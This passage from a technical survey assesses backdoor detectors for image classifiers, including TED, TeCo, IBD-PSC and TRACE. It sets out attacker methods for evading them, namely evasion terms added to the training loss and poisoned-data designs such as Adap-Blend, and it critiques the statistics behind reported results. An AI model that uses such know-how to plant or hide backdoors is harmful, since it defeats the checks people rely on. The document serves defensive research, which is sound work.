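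When the network mistakes a clean frog image for an airplane, the image's activations also begin among those of frogs and end among those of airplanes. TED should therefore flag many of the network's mistakes on clean images along with the triggered inputs, though the tests don't isolate this effect. An operator may not mind, but on a network that misclassifies 6% of clean images, these mistakes could make up a large share of the false alarms.

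### TED's results

The main test used SSDT, an attack that Mo and colleagues built to defeat detectors that examine one layer. Every image gets its own trigger, and the trigger works only on images of one class. The network has to recognise that class before the backdoor can act, so the trigger doesn't overwhelm the image's ordinary features. The attack succeeded on 98.4% of the CIFAR-10 images it was meant to affect.

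TED flagged all SSDT trigger samples on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with false alarms on about 5% of clean images. STRIP, the blending detector, caught none on CIFAR-10. Beatrix, which checks for unusual correlations between activations, caught 90%, but it also flagged 47% of the images that carried a trigger but didn't activate the backdoor, compared with 4% for TED. Mo and colleagues count these as false alarms, although someone who submits such images probably has malicious intent.

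On three other attacks the picture is less one-sided:

- Against the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, TED caught 91.6% of trigger samples and Beatrix 99.0%.
- TaCT uses one fixed trigger that works on a single class. On CIFAR-10, TED caught 95% of its trigger samples with 0.75% false alarms, and 99% with 2%. SCAn, a detector designed for this attack, needed only 0.48% false alarms to catch 99%, but it has to see about 50 trigger samples before it becomes reliable. TED can judge the first one.
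- In the composite attack the trigger consists of ordinary image content. TED's AUROC was 0.985, against 0.969 for Beatrix.

The composite result depended on which layers' outputs TED used. The network had only four layers, and the AUROC was 0.742 when TED used only the outputs of the convolutions. Adding the outputs of the other operations raised it to 0.985. The choice mattered less on a much deeper network. TED also did well on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, with an AUROC of 0.997 against SSDT. It was weaker on faces of 83 celebrities (0.930), and it flagged about a fifth of clean inputs on text classifiers.

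A threshold that rejects 5% of clean lists will also reject about 5% of inputs to a network without any backdoor. Mo and colleagues tried a stricter rule on CIFAR-10, flagging only scores more than four standard deviations above the clean average. False alarms on a clean network dropped to 0.7%, and TED still caught 92.4% of SSDT samples on the backdoored network. The stricter rule is much better for a service with mostly honest users, though its false alarm rate is still several times the 0.1% needed when one input in a thousand carries a trigger.

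### Pooled classes and equal layers

In their 2025 work on TED-LaST, Mo and colleagues trace TED's failures to two design choices. First, TED fits one outlier detector to the clean lists of all classes together, even though classes take different paths through the network. Airplanes against a blue sky might settle among other airplanes at the second layer, while cats might stay mixed with dogs until near the end. Because late settling is normal for cats, a pooled detector has to accept it, and will then also accept a marked frog that settles late among the airplanes.

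TED-LaST fits a separate detector for each predicted class, so it compares an input classified as "airplane" only with the paths of clean airplane images. This needs more data per class. TED used 20 clean images per class, and its lists on CIFAR-10 had 17 ranks. Twenty lists would be few for learning how 17 ranks normally vary together. TED-LaST uses 200 clean images per class.

TED's second weakness is that all layers count equally. If an attack disturbs the path at only two or three layers, ordinary variation at the others can hide it. TED-LaST therefore weights the layers by how well they separate the clean classes. To measure this, it treats the clean samples at a layer as points in a graph, with links between neighbours, and computes the graph's modularity:

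$$Q=\sum_{i=1}^{c}\left[\frac{E_i}{E}-\left(\frac{D_i}{2E}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $E$ is the number of links, $E_i$ is the number with both ends in class $i$, and $D_i$ is the number of link ends attached to class $i$. The first term is the share of links that stay inside the class, and the second is the share expected if the same links joined points at random. For example, suppose there are two classes and 20 links. If ten links lie inside each class and none between them, each class contributes $0.5-0.25$ and $Q$ is 0.5. If five lie inside each class and ten run between them, each contributes $0.25-0.25$ and $Q$ is 0.

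A layer with high modularity gets more weight. This makes sense given the chance ranks above, because a high rank is weak evidence in a layer where the classes are still mixed. But the weights come from clean data alone, so they can't adapt to an attack that leaves its traces in a poorly separated layer.

Mo and colleagues also summarise how much an input moves on its way through the network. The cumulative topological distance is the sum of the rank changes between successive layers:

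$$\mathrm{CTD}(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{N-1}\left|K_{l+1}(x)-K_l(x)\right|$$

In the example, the sum is 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 5 for the clean airplane and 13 + 6 + 33 + 7 = 59 for the marked frog. The sum measures total movement but not its timing, which the full list of ranks preserves. If the ranks only decrease, the sum equals the first rank minus the last, whether the drop happens in one jump or a little at every layer.

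TED-LaST has an AUROC of 1 against both BadNets and SSDT. The original TED already caught every SSDT sample, so these results can't show how much TED-LaST's two changes improve detection. The evidence for the changes comes from attacks that blend trigger samples with clean ones, which a later section covers.

### A tube around each class

Ranks can also miss abnormal activations because they don't measure distance. An activation can be far from those of every reference image and still have an airplane as its nearest neighbour. Its rank is then 1, the same as for an ordinary airplane. *TED++* shows this in a network attacked with Trojan, whose trigger is optimised to excite chosen neurons. At some of the middle layers, most trigger samples had left the region of clean activations but still got the best possible rank. The problem gets worse when the defender has few reference images, because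 there is more empty space between them.

TED++ adds a distance check at each layer. It models the clean activations of a class as a thin surface with a tube around it. If an input's activation falls outside the tube of its predicted class, TED++ replaces the input's rank at that layer with the worst possible rank, which equals the total number of reference images. Otherwise, it keeps the ordinary rank.

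The tube's radius comes from the reference images. TED++ finds the airplane nearest to the input, then that airplane's own nearest neighbours in its class, and uses the largest of those distances as the radius. By default it looks at half the reference images of the class, rounded up, so three when there are five. Suppose these three lie within a distance of 4 from the nearest airplane, and the input lies 9 away from it. With five images for each of ten classes, the input's rank becomes 50 instead of 1. (The formal definition in the paper measures distances among the input's own nearest neighbours. With two images per class it would consider only one neighbour and give a radius of zero, so the experiments presumably used the version described here.)

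The last step again uses PCA on the clean lists. TED++ rebuilds each list $R(x)$ from the first few principal components and flags the input if the squared error is large:

$$e(x)=\left\|R(x)-U_KU_K^{\top}R(x)\right\|_2^2>\theta$$

The columns of $U_K$ are the $K$ main directions of variation in the clean lists, and $\theta$ is a threshold set on clean images. A jump to rank 50 at a layer where clean airplane images never go above 10 is hard to rebuild from those directions, so it produces a large error.

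The main advantage is the small amount of clean data. The averages below cover seven attacks (BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Trojan, input-aware, TaCT and SSDT) and leave out two that blend trigger samples with clean ones:

| Clean images per class | TED, CIFAR-10 | TED++, CIFAR-10 | TED, GTSRB | TED++, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.890 | 0.991 | 0.962 | 0.977 |
| 5 | 0.854 | 0.967 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
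| 2 | 0.729 | 0.945 | 0.684 | 0.870 |

TED mostly fails with two reference images per class. Its AUROC against Blended on GTSRB was 0.14, meaning it usually ranked clean images as more suspicious than trigger samples. One reason for the failures is that two images per class gives only 20 reference images on CIFAR-10, so ranks cannot go very high.

With five images per class, TED++ also had a higher average than IBD-PSC, which scored 0.893 on CIFAR-10 and 0.814 on GTSRB over the same seven attacks. On CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC did better against all five attacks whose trigger works on every class, including WaNet (0.974 against 0.917). TED++ owed its higher average there to TaCT and SSDT, whose triggers work on one class only. It scored 1.000 and 0.998 against these, while IBD-PSC scored 0.834 and 0.485. This fits IBD-PSC's trouble with backdoors that depend on the normal task. TED++ doesn't have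 this trouble because a triggered input's activations still have to move from its true class to the target class.

Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes, was harder. TED++ scored 0.882 against BadNets and 0.792 against SSDT, compared with 0.951 and 0.335 for IBD-PSC.

### How far to trust these numbers

The CIFAR-10 figures for TED and TED++ seem to rest on very small test sets. In the main comparison and in the tests with different amounts of clean data, every AUROC for a single attack is a multiple of 0.0004, or 1/2,500, as it would be if 50 trigger samples were compared with 50 clean ones. Most of the F1 scores fit the same counts. If so, an AUROC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.03. The gaps on TaCT and SSDT are far too large to be chance, but a difference of a point or two between detectors could easily be chance.

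Against SSDT, TED++ had an AUROC of 0.998 but an F1 of 0.917. With 50 trigger samples and 50 clean ones, that F1 corresponds to catching every trigger sample and flagging 9 clean ones, a false positive rate of 18%. TED++ ranked the samples almost perfectly, but its threshold was much too low, perhaps because 50 clean lists are too few to set one.

Published results for TED also disagree. Mo and colleagues reported that on CIFAR-10 it caught 95% of TaCT samples with a 0.75% false alarm rate and 99% with a 2% rate, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.98. *TED++* reports an AUROC of 0.743 for TED against the same attack and dataset, with the same 20 clean images per class. The two tests used different networks, which may explain some of the gap, but a detector whose performance depends this much on the network is hard to recommend based on either result.

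### What a defender has to supply

All three detectors need white-box access and clean images with correct labels, and they keep the activations of those images for comparison. The amounts differ a lot. In a ResNet-18 built for CIFAR-10, the 17 main convolutional layers produce about 557,000 values per image, or 2.2 megabytes at four bytes each. Stored in full, the reference data for that network would come to:

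| Detector | Clean images per class | Images for ten classes | Stored activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED | 20 | 200 | 0.45 GB |
| TED-LaST | 200 | 2,000 | 4.5 GB |
| TED++ | 5 | 50 | 0.11 GB |

IBD-PSC needs about 100 clean images and stores no activations, but it runs five altered networks for each input. The TED family runs the network once, then computes one distance per reference image at every layer. *TED++* reports inference times comparable to those of earlier detectors on CIFAR-10, but says the method can require a lot of computation in very deep networks. The computation also grows with the number of classes: at 20 images per class, the 1,000 classes of the full ImageNet would require 20,000 reference images.

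With that many classes, a defender may have no clean images for some of them. If the network predicts a class without reference images, TED++ instead checks the input against the most probable class that has some. With four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes missing, the average AUROC over all nine attacks fell from 0.967 to 0.880. The workaround is riskiest when the missing class is the attacker's target. A marked frog that the network labels "airplane" would then be checked against its second most probable class, and if that is "frog", its path through the early layers will look normal.

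## Adding a term to the training loss to pass the check

Most of the backdoors in the tests so far came from attackers who ignored the detector. An attacker who runs the training and knows which detector the victim will use can do better. Training lowers whatever the loss contains, so the attacker adds a quantity that is large when the detector could tell trigger samples from clean ones:

$$\mathcal{J}=\mathcal{J}_{\text{backdoor}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{evade}}$$

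The first part is the usual backdoor loss. The second part is the evasion term, which is small when the detector would give clean and trigger samples similar scores. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two, and setting it to zero gives an ordinary backdoor. If $\lambda$ is very high, training may lower the evasion term but leave the network without its accuracy or its backdoor. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) introduced this general form, with a term that penalises differences between the internal representations of clean and trigger inputs.

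Papers that propose a detector often test its robustness with an attack of this kind. The same researchers then design both the detector and the attack, and they have less reason than a real attacker to make the attack succeed. Training proceeds in small steps and needs a loss that changes smoothly, but many consistency scores count how often a label changes, so the evasion term is usually a smooth approximation of the score. If the approximation is poor, the attack can fail even though the detector is weak.

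Failed triggers can also lower the AUROC, so each result needs the same network's attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy beside it.

### SCALE-UP and the reply about noise

SCALE-UP brightens an image and flags it if the label survives. Guo and colleagues wrote an evasion term that makes the label of a trigger sample change when the image is brightened:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{evade}}=\sum_{j}\mathcal{L}\big(f(n\cdot x'_j),\,y_j\big)$$

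Here $x'_j$ is a trigger sample, $n$ is the brightening factor and $y_j$ is the image's true label. The network learns to classify a marked frog as "airplane" at normal brightness and as "frog" after brightening. The term had a weight of 1.

The added loss term was tested on one attack and one dataset, BadNets on CIFAR-10. It reduced SCALE-UP's AUROC from 0.971 to 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. SCALE-UP's designers expected this and don't dispute that the attack evades their detector.

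Guo and colleagues reply that the new backdoor is fragile. Random Gaussian noise with a magnitude below 0.3, on pixel values from 0 to 1, greatly reduced the evasive attack's success rate but barely lowered that of ordinary BadNets. A defender could therefore add noise to incoming images. They suspect that the extra term limits how well the network generalises from its trigger samples, but leave the mechanism to future work.

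The choice of trigger may explain this more specifically. The BadNets trigger in the initial experiments was a square of 4 by 4 random pixel values, so brightening changes the trigger itself. If this experiment used the same trigger, a network trained to ignore brightened copies may have learned to respond only to pixel values close to the original ones, and noise changes those values too. A white square looks the same after brightening, so to evade SCALE-UP with that trigger, the network would have to rely on something else, such as the brightness of the rest of the picture. The experiment doesn't test whether such a backdoor would tolerate noise better or worse.

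The reply has other weaknesses. Adding noise is a second defence, and it can make the network misclassify clean images. The noise test measured only trigger samples, so it's unclear how many clean images the network would misclassify at the same noise level. Some ordinary backdoors also fail under noise, and Guo and colleagues left WaNet and ISSBA out of a separate noise experiment for this reason. Finally, the simulated attacker didn't know that the defender would add noise. If a defender adds noise to every input, the noise is part of the defence, and a fair test would have to let the attacker know about it.

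The published results also don't include the evasive network's accuracy on clean images. If it misclassified many of them, the victim might reject the network before running SCALE-UP.

### TeCo: one attack that evades cheaply

TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption to an image and flags it if its label is much more robust to some than to others. The evasion term from Liu and colleagues compares each trigger sample $\hat{x}$ with the clean image $x$ it came from:

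$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{evade}}=\sum_{\hat{x}}\sum_{k=1}^{15}\sum_{n=1}^{5}\big(\Delta_{k,n}(x)-\Delta_{k,n}(\hat{x})\big)^2$$

$\Delta_{k,n}(x)$ is the mean squared change in the network's output when corruption $k$ at severity $n$ is applied to $x$. If strong blur changes the output by 0.02 for a clean frog and by 0.18 for the marked one, that pair adds $0.16^2$, or about 0.026, to the sum. When the sum is near zero, each corruption changes the output by about the same amount for clean and trigger samples, which leaves TeCo no difference to measure.

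This condition is stricter than evasion requires. TeCo's score depends only on how widely the 15 recorded severities are spread, so two images could get the same score while responding differently to blur and to noise. Any drawback for the attacker may therefore come partly from the choice of loss term.

Liu and colleagues tried three weights on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, with SSBA (the sample-specific noise attack also known as ISSBA) and with LF, whose trigger is a smooth, low-frequency pattern over the whole image:

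| Attack | Weight | AUROC of TeCo | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0 | 0.911 | 0.915 | 0.950 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.675 | 0.855 | 0.300 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.657 | 0.798 | 0.372 |
| | 0.001 | 0.576 | 0.511 | 0.739 |
| LF | 0 | 0.939 | 0.929 | 0.989 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.867 | 0.896 | 0.948 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.922 | 0.886 | 0.950 |
| | 0.001 | 0.859 | 0.802 | 0.944 |
| SSBA | 0 | 0.868 | 0.927 | 0.972 |
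| | 0.00001 | 0.591 | 0.898 | 0.917 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.648 | 0.893 | 0.916 |
| | 0.001 | 0.713 | 0.713 | 0.918 |

The BadNets results support the designers' view that evading the check greatly weakens the backdoor or reduces accuracy on clean images. At the two smaller weights on the added loss term, most triggers fail, and those failures alone could explain the drop in AUROC. At the largest weight, the backdoor works about three-quarters of the time, but the network classifies only half of clean images correctly, which any customer would notice.

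The SSBA results contradict that view. At the smallest weight, TeCo's AUROC is 0.591, while clean accuracy falls by about three percentage points and ASR by about five and a half. Failed triggers can't explain the drop in AUROC. If TeCo caught every working trigger and did no better than chance on the failed ones, its AUROC would be 0.96.

The AUROC also limits the recall a defender could get with any threshold. An ROC curve never goes down, so if TeCo's recall were $r$ at a false positive rate of 5%, the area under the rest of the curve would be at least $0.95r$. With an AUROC of 0.591, $r$ can't exceed 0.62, so at least 38% of trigger samples would pass the filter at that rate. Only 8.3% of trigger samples fail to get the target label, so at least 29% would both pass the filter and get that label.

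For SSBA, a larger weight made evasion less effective and increased its drawbacks for the attacker. The smallest weight tested worked best for the attacker, so the experiment doesn't show how low the AUROC can go. The LF results, 0.867, 0.922 and 0.859, show no clear trend. With about 9,000 trigger samples and 10,000 clean ones, the choice of test images can't account for gaps that large, so they must come from the weights or from chance differences between training runs. Liu and colleagues don't report repeated runs, and one run per setting isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

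The researchers plotted the SSBA network's internal representations to see what had changed. In the network trained with the evasion term, the trigger samples had moved from the edge of the plot to its centre, where they were about equally far from the clean classes. The researchers note that placing trigger samples there could be a general way to attack TeCo, but they doubt that it is easy, because the same attack did much worse on two other datasets. With the smallest weight on the evasion term, TeCo's AUROC was 0.910 on GTSRB and 0.914 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs), compared with 0.943 and 0.968 without the term.

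Those two results favor TeCo, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Liu and colleagues report detection rates for these networks but neither ASR nor clean accuracy. They also reused the term's weight from CIFAR-10, although the same weight may have a different effect on another dataset. The term averages squared changes over all classes. If the outputs are probabilities and the answer flips completely from one class to another, the average is 2/10 with ten classes and 2/100 with a hundred. The term then squares the difference between two such averages, so the same flip contributes a hundredth as much on CIFAR-100. The attack may have failed there because the term had too little influence.

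Even these results include many errors. At the threshold used for the published rates, TeCo flagged 13.1% of clean images on GTSRB and missed 8.9% of trigger samples. On CIFAR-100, it flagged 5.8% and missed 11.5%.

### IBD-PSC: an attacker who expected the wrong layers

IBD-PSC enlarges the parameters of a network's last batch normalisation layers and flags an input if the altered networks stay confident in its label. It works because clean images lose their labels under this change. The evasion term from Hou and colleagues therefore concerns clean images, unlike the one for SCALE-UP:

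$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{evade}}=\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\hat F_k(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

$\hat F_k$ is the network with its last $k$ layers enlarged, $x_i$ is a clean image and $y_i$ is its label. A low value means that the altered network still classifies clean frog images as frogs, so predictions are stable for both clean and trigger samples and the detector can't tell them apart.

Hou and colleagues weighted the backdoor loss by $\alpha$ and the evasion term by $1-\alpha$, and tested four settings on CIFAR-10. For BadNets and for BATT, the rotation attack, the AUROC never fell below 0.979. WaNet was the only attack that did noticeably better with the term than without it:

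| Weight of the evasion term | AUROC of IBD-PSC | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.819 | 0.879 | 0.813 |
| 0.1 | 0.931 | 0.877 | 0.935 |
| 0.5 | 0.956 | 0.891 | 0.977 |
| 0.8 | 0.947 | 0.906 | 0.948 |

Without the term, the AUROC against WaNet was 0.984 and the ASR was 99.7%. Evasion was again strongest at the smallest weight tested, but that network was also the only one with a clearly weaker backdoor. This result may be a real effect or a single unlucky training run.

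The reported AUROC is also oddly close to the reported ASR, within 0.006 in eleven of the twelve combinations of attack and weight. For WaNet at the smallest weight they are 0.819 and 0.813, and for BATT at the largest weight both are 0.986. This could happen if the test counted failed triggers as positives and IBD-PSC ranked every working trigger above the clean images and every failed one below them. The AUROC would then equal the ASR, and the 0.819 would reflect failed triggers rather than evasion. An error in compiling the tables is also possible. A separate AUROC for the working triggers would settle the question.

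Hou and colleagues attribute the detector's resistance mostly to how it chooses layers. The defender raises $k$ until the predicted labels of most clean images change. On a network trained with the evasion term, clean images kept their labels at lower values of $k$, so the defender raised it to 15, compared with 10 on an ordinary backdoored network. The attacker had therefore trained the network to withstand a different change from the one the defender made.

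This is an advantage over a fixed test, since the defender measures the network as it is. But the selection procedure is published as part of IBD-PSC, and although Hou and colleagues describe their attacker as having complete knowledge of the defence, the one they simulated accounted for the score but not the selection. Their experiment therefore shows that IBD-PSC withstands an attacker who guesses the wrong layers, but not whether it withstands one who takes the selection into account. The procedure also has limited room to adjust, because with $k=15$ the five altered networks already change between 15 and 19 of the 20 batch normalisation layers.

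A second design works on the trigger samples instead, training the altered network to give the target label a probability of only 0.8 on them, below the detector's threshold of 0.9. At the highest setting, the network's clean accuracy fell to 10.1% with BadNets, the level of random guessing, and to 46.3% with BATT. The BadNets network gave the target label to 99.6% of the clean images it misclassified, compared with 14.7% for an ordinary backdoored network. Hou and colleagues think the 0.8 goal is harder to fit, so the network begins to associate ordinary image features, as well as the trigger, with the target class.

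WaNet was the exception again. At the lowest setting, the term barely affected its clean accuracy (90.9%) or ASR (99.9%), but IBD-PSC still detected it almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The lowest AUROC in any test of this design was 0.874, against BadNets. Hou and colleagues also tried training the altered network to give trigger samples their true labels, which kept the network from learning the backdoor. Training it to give them some other wrong label reduced clean accuracy by more than 30 percentage points.

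### Whether evasion has to weaken the attack

Several of these papers report that their own attack failed, and also argue that an attacker can't keep a backdoor working while passing the check, because the backdoor and the evasion term require opposing changes to the network.

Liu and colleagues trained ordinary backdoors with BadNets, LF and SSBA, and measured the evasion term without optimising it. The term rose as the backdoor loss fell. They conclude that the conflict between the two is hard to avoid by changing the type of trigger. Zhang and colleagues did the same for TRACE, their detector for object detection models, and saw the same pattern.

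The observation explains why TeCo and TRACE work on ordinary backdoors, but it doesn't rule out a model in which both losses are low. Take a model with two parameters $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0, with a backdoor loss of $(a-1)^2$ and an evasion term of $(a-b)^2$. Training on the backdoor loss alone moves $a$ to 1 and leaves $b$ at 0, so the backdoor loss falls from 1 to 0 while the evasion term rises from 0 to 1. Training on their sum would instead bring both to zero, at $a=b=1$, so their moving in opposite directions in the first case doesn't mean that they conflict.

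The evasion term is also likely to rise simply because it starts close to zero. An untrained network gives nearly the same output for every image, so clean and trigger samples respond alike to any disturbance. The term therefore has little room to fall once the network begins to learn.

Better evidence comes from training on both losses. The evasion term for TRACE penalises any difference between clean and trigger images in the two variances that the detector measures, one over changing backgrounds and one over the positions of a pasted stop sign. Zhang and colleagues tested it with OGA, which makes a false object appear, ODA, which makes a real one vanish, and RMA, which changes an object's class:

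| Weight | OGA: AUROC | OGA: ASR | ODA: AUROC | ODA: ASR | RMA: AUROC | RMA: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.942 | 0.975 | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 | 0.947 |
| 0.00005 | 0.879 | 0.944 | 0.794 | 0.841 | 0.886 | 0.933 |
| 0.0001 | 0.747 | 0.843 | 0.576 | 0.752 | 0.702 | 0.810 |
| 0.0005 | 0.620 | 0.733 | 0.594 | 0.583 | 0.614 | 0.681 |

For OGA and RMA, AUROC and ASR fall together, which is the trade-off the designers describe. For ODA, a weight of 0.0001 gives the attacker both a higher ASR and a lower AUROC than 0.0005 does, so more evasion doesn't always mean a weaker attack. An ASR of 75% is still dangerous, since it could mean that a trigger hides a pedestrian from a car three times out of four. TRACE's AUROC at that setting was 0.576. If TRACE did no better than guess on the failed triggers, its AUROC on the working ones would be about 0.60. The published results don't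 show how well these networks detect ordinary objects, so it is unknown whether the added term makes that detection worse.

Huang and colleagues make the strictest form of the claim, that an attacker has to sacrifice either success or stealth. Their detector flags an image if a suspiciously small part of it is enough to produce the network's output. Their evasion term trains the network to be equally sensitive to every pixel of a trigger sample, which is meant to make that part larger. They tested eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, far more than the other teams, but used only one weight for the evasion term. The detector's AUROC stayed above 0.8 against five of the attacks, including BadNets and Blended, and BadNets kept an ASR of 100%. For three attacks that restyle the whole image, the sufficient part did grow, but the ASR fell to 40% or less. WaNet and two others lost much of their success, and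 the detector still caught them.

The three restyling attacks fit the claim. The BadNets result is weaker evidence for or against it, because that backdoor kept its full strength and the added loss term didn't hide it. Sensitivity to pixels is only a rough substitute for the size of the sufficient part, and a different substitute or weight might give a different result.

A common standard makes the CIFAR-10 results easier to compare. Suppose that an attacker needs a clean accuracy of at least 0.89 and an ASR of at least 0.90. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but most buyers would accept such a network and the backdoor would be reliable. These are the lowest AUROCs among the networks that qualify, counting only the first of the two designs for IBD-PSC:

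| Detector | Attack | Lowest AUROC among usable networks |
|---|---|---|
| TeCo | BadNets | none qualifies |
| TeCo | LF | 0.867 |
| TeCo | SSBA | 0.591 |
| IBD-PSC | BadNets | 0.996 |
| IBD-PSC | WaNet | 0.947 |
| IBD-PSC | BATT | none qualifies |

By this standard, IBD-PSC did much better than its headline figure of 0.819 suggests, because the network that produced that figure meets neither part of the standard. TeCo did much worse than an average over attacks would suggest. The comparison is slightly unfair to TeCo, because its simulated attacker targeted the whole procedure, while the attacker in the IBD-PSC test didn't account for the choice of layers.

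The SSBA network evaded the check and was still clearly usable, so evasion doesn't always ruin the attack. The results are still consistent with evasion usually making the network somewhat worse, since every evasive network with complete results lost some clean accuracy or some ASR. But these experiments covered only a few weights for the added loss term and one design at a time, so the measured losses are upper limits on what an attacker would have to accept.

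### What a convincing test reports

The four main tests differ widely in what they cover:

| Detector | Weights above zero | Attacks | Datasets | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP | 1 | 1 | CIFAR-10 | only in the noise test | no |
| TeCo | 3 | 3 | CIFAR-10, plus one attack and weight on GTSRB and CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 only | CIFAR-10 only |
| TRACE | 4 | 3 | not stated | yes | no |
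| IBD-PSC, first design | 4 | 3 | CIFAR-10 | yes | yes |

None of the four reports includes repeated runs with different random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the order of the training images. Seeds matter more here than in an ordinary comparison of detectors because an attacker can train twenty networks, test each against the detector, and release the one that passes. A defender therefore needs to know the worst result among the usable networks as well as the average. One run per setting gives neither, so a single low value such as the 0.819 for WaNet is hard to interpret.

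Detection, ASR and clean accuracy have to be measured on the same network. If a paper reports the lowest AUROC from one setting and the highest ASR from another, there may be no network that achieves both. Papers should also report AUROC separately for triggers that work, and include recall at a low false positive rate because AUROC is not very informative when triggers are rare. The baseline is a network trained with the added term's weight set to zero, which is missing from the TRACE results.

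Researchers should test a range of weights wide enough that evasion gets worse at both ends. In the tests of TeCo with SSBA and of IBD-PSC with WaNet, the lowest AUROC came at the smallest weight above zero, so neither test established the attacker's best weight. Researchers also need to choose the weights separately for each dataset, because the size of the evasion term can depend on the number of classes.

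When an attack fails, the value of the evasion term at the end of training helps to explain why. If the term stayed high, the optimisation failed, and the detector hasn't been seriously tested. If the term fell but the detector still worked, the term was a poor proxy for the detector's score. The failure favours the detector when lowering the term does make clean and trigger scores alike, but the network can get there only by losing its accuracy or its backdoor. Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues plotted the term for networks trained without it, so their plots can't be used to tell these cases apart.

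Finally, the simulated attacker should know every step the defender will carry out, including the choice of layers, the threshold and any noise added to the input. If the defender makes random choices at detection time, the attacker can know about them but not how they will turn out. The network and a small clean set determine IBD-PSC's choice of layers, however, so an attacker who has the network and similar images can run the same procedure.

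## Evading the check by changing only the training data

An attacker who only supplies data can't add an evasion term to the loss, because the victim runs the training. But the loss is an average over the training set, so the images and labels in that set still determine what the network learns. The attacker can choose them to plant a backdoor that works but depends less on the trigger.

Most consistency checks rely on a strong link between the trigger and the target label. In an ordinary attack, every training image with the white square is labeled "airplane", so training can keep raising the square's influence without increasing the loss on any sample, until the square outweighs everything else in the picture. The model therefore still predicts "airplane" when STRIP blends another image into a frog image marked with the square, or when SCALE-UP brightens it. If the square only just outweighs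 the frog, a small disturbance can bring back the label "frog", and the marked image changes its label about as easily as a clean one. Detectors that follow activations through the layers have a similar problem, since the activations should shift less abruptly from frog-like to airplane-like if the frog features still count.

### Four ways to weaken the link

The simplest change is to poison fewer images. Training then does less to strengthen the network's response to the trigger, but the few poisoned images still all have the same label.

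Mo and colleagues describe three further changes, which they call laundry, slow release and target mapping. In laundry, the attacker adds the trigger to some images but leaves their true labels in place. These images penalise a network that relies on the trigger alone. Suppose half of the frog images with the trigger are labelled "airplane" and half are labelled "frog". The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the assigned label. A network that gives every one of these images a 99.9% probability of "airplane" and 0.1% of "frog" has a loss of 0.001 on the first half and 6.9 on the second, or about 3.5 on average. If it gives each label 50%, the average is 0.69. To get a lower loss, it has to use other details of the images as well as the trigger.

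Slow release means training on a partial or faint trigger and attacking with the full one. Suppose the trigger has 16 pieces, each adding one point to the score for "airplane", while a frog's features give "frog" a lead of 8 points. The two scores then tie on a training image of a frog with 8 pieces, but the full trigger makes "airplane" win by 8 points. Real networks don't add up scores this neatly, but the example shows how a backdoor can look weak in training and still work.

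In target mapping, one trigger leads to several targets. The target can depend on the image's true class, so that the same square makes the network label frogs as airplanes and cats as ships. It can also depend on the trigger's strength. As in all-to-all attacks, the network has to recognise the image's true class before it can output the attacker's target.

### Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) presented two attacks that train with a weaker trigger than the one used at test time and include some triggered images with their true labels. Adap-Blend cuts a faint full-image pattern into 16 pieces and puts a random half of them on each poisoned training image. Adap-Patch puts one of four semi-transparent patches on each poisoned training image and uses two opaque patches together at test time.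 On CIFAR-10, each attack gave the target label to 150 triggered images, or 0.3% of the training set. Adap-Blend added another 150 triggered images with their true labels, and Adap-Patch added 300.

Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch mainly targeted defences that screen the training set by looking for a separate cluster of poisoned images in the network's last hidden layer. The strongest of these defences, SPECTRE, removed at least 96% of the poisoned images in each of six earlier attacks, but only 6.9% for Adap-Blend and none for Adap-Patch. Without a defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was 76.5% for Adap-Blend and 97.5% for Adap-Patch. Both attacks kept clean accuracy within half a percentage point of an unpoisoned network's 92.0%.

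Qi and colleagues also tested the parts of Adap-Blend separately. The last column below gives the ASR after SPECTRE had screened the data and the victim had trained a new network on what was left:

| Attack | ASR | Poisoned images removed | ASR after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Blended, 150 images | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary Blended, 50 images | 69.7% | 84.0% | 8.7% |
| Partial triggers only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
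| Correctly labelled triggers only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Both (Adap-Blend) | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

Poisoning fewer images did little to hide them. Labelling the poisoned images correctly hid them much better but made the backdoor unreliable, and using partial triggers recovered much of the lost success. With 200 correctly labelled images instead of 150, SPECTRE removed nothing, but with 450 the attack success rate fell to 56.5%.

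Evasion also depends on which classes the correctly labelled images come from. TaCT, an older attack, takes them from a few "cover" classes, so the trigger works only on images of one source class. SPECTRE removed all of TaCT's poisoned images, and still removed at least 90% when Qi and colleagues used Adap-Patch's varied patches in TaCT. A network can fit TaCT's data with a fairly simple rule that combines the trigger with the source class. Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch choose the correctly labelled images at random from all classes, so no such rule fits their data.

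These results apply to defences that screen training data, where the defender has many poisoned images to compare. A detector that checks inputs one at a time receives the full trigger, which is stronger than any trigger in the training set, so an attack that evades one kind of defence may not evade the other.

### Tests at low poisoning rates

The ablation above shows that, at least against SPECTRE, a low poisoning rate isn't enough to evade detection. It is still necessary, because Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch both became much easier to detect with 1,000 target-labelled images. A test that only lowers the rate of an ordinary attack is therefore a mild one. Guo and colleagues, however, cite the work on these two attacks as evidence that lowering the rate is a simple and effective way to evade detection.

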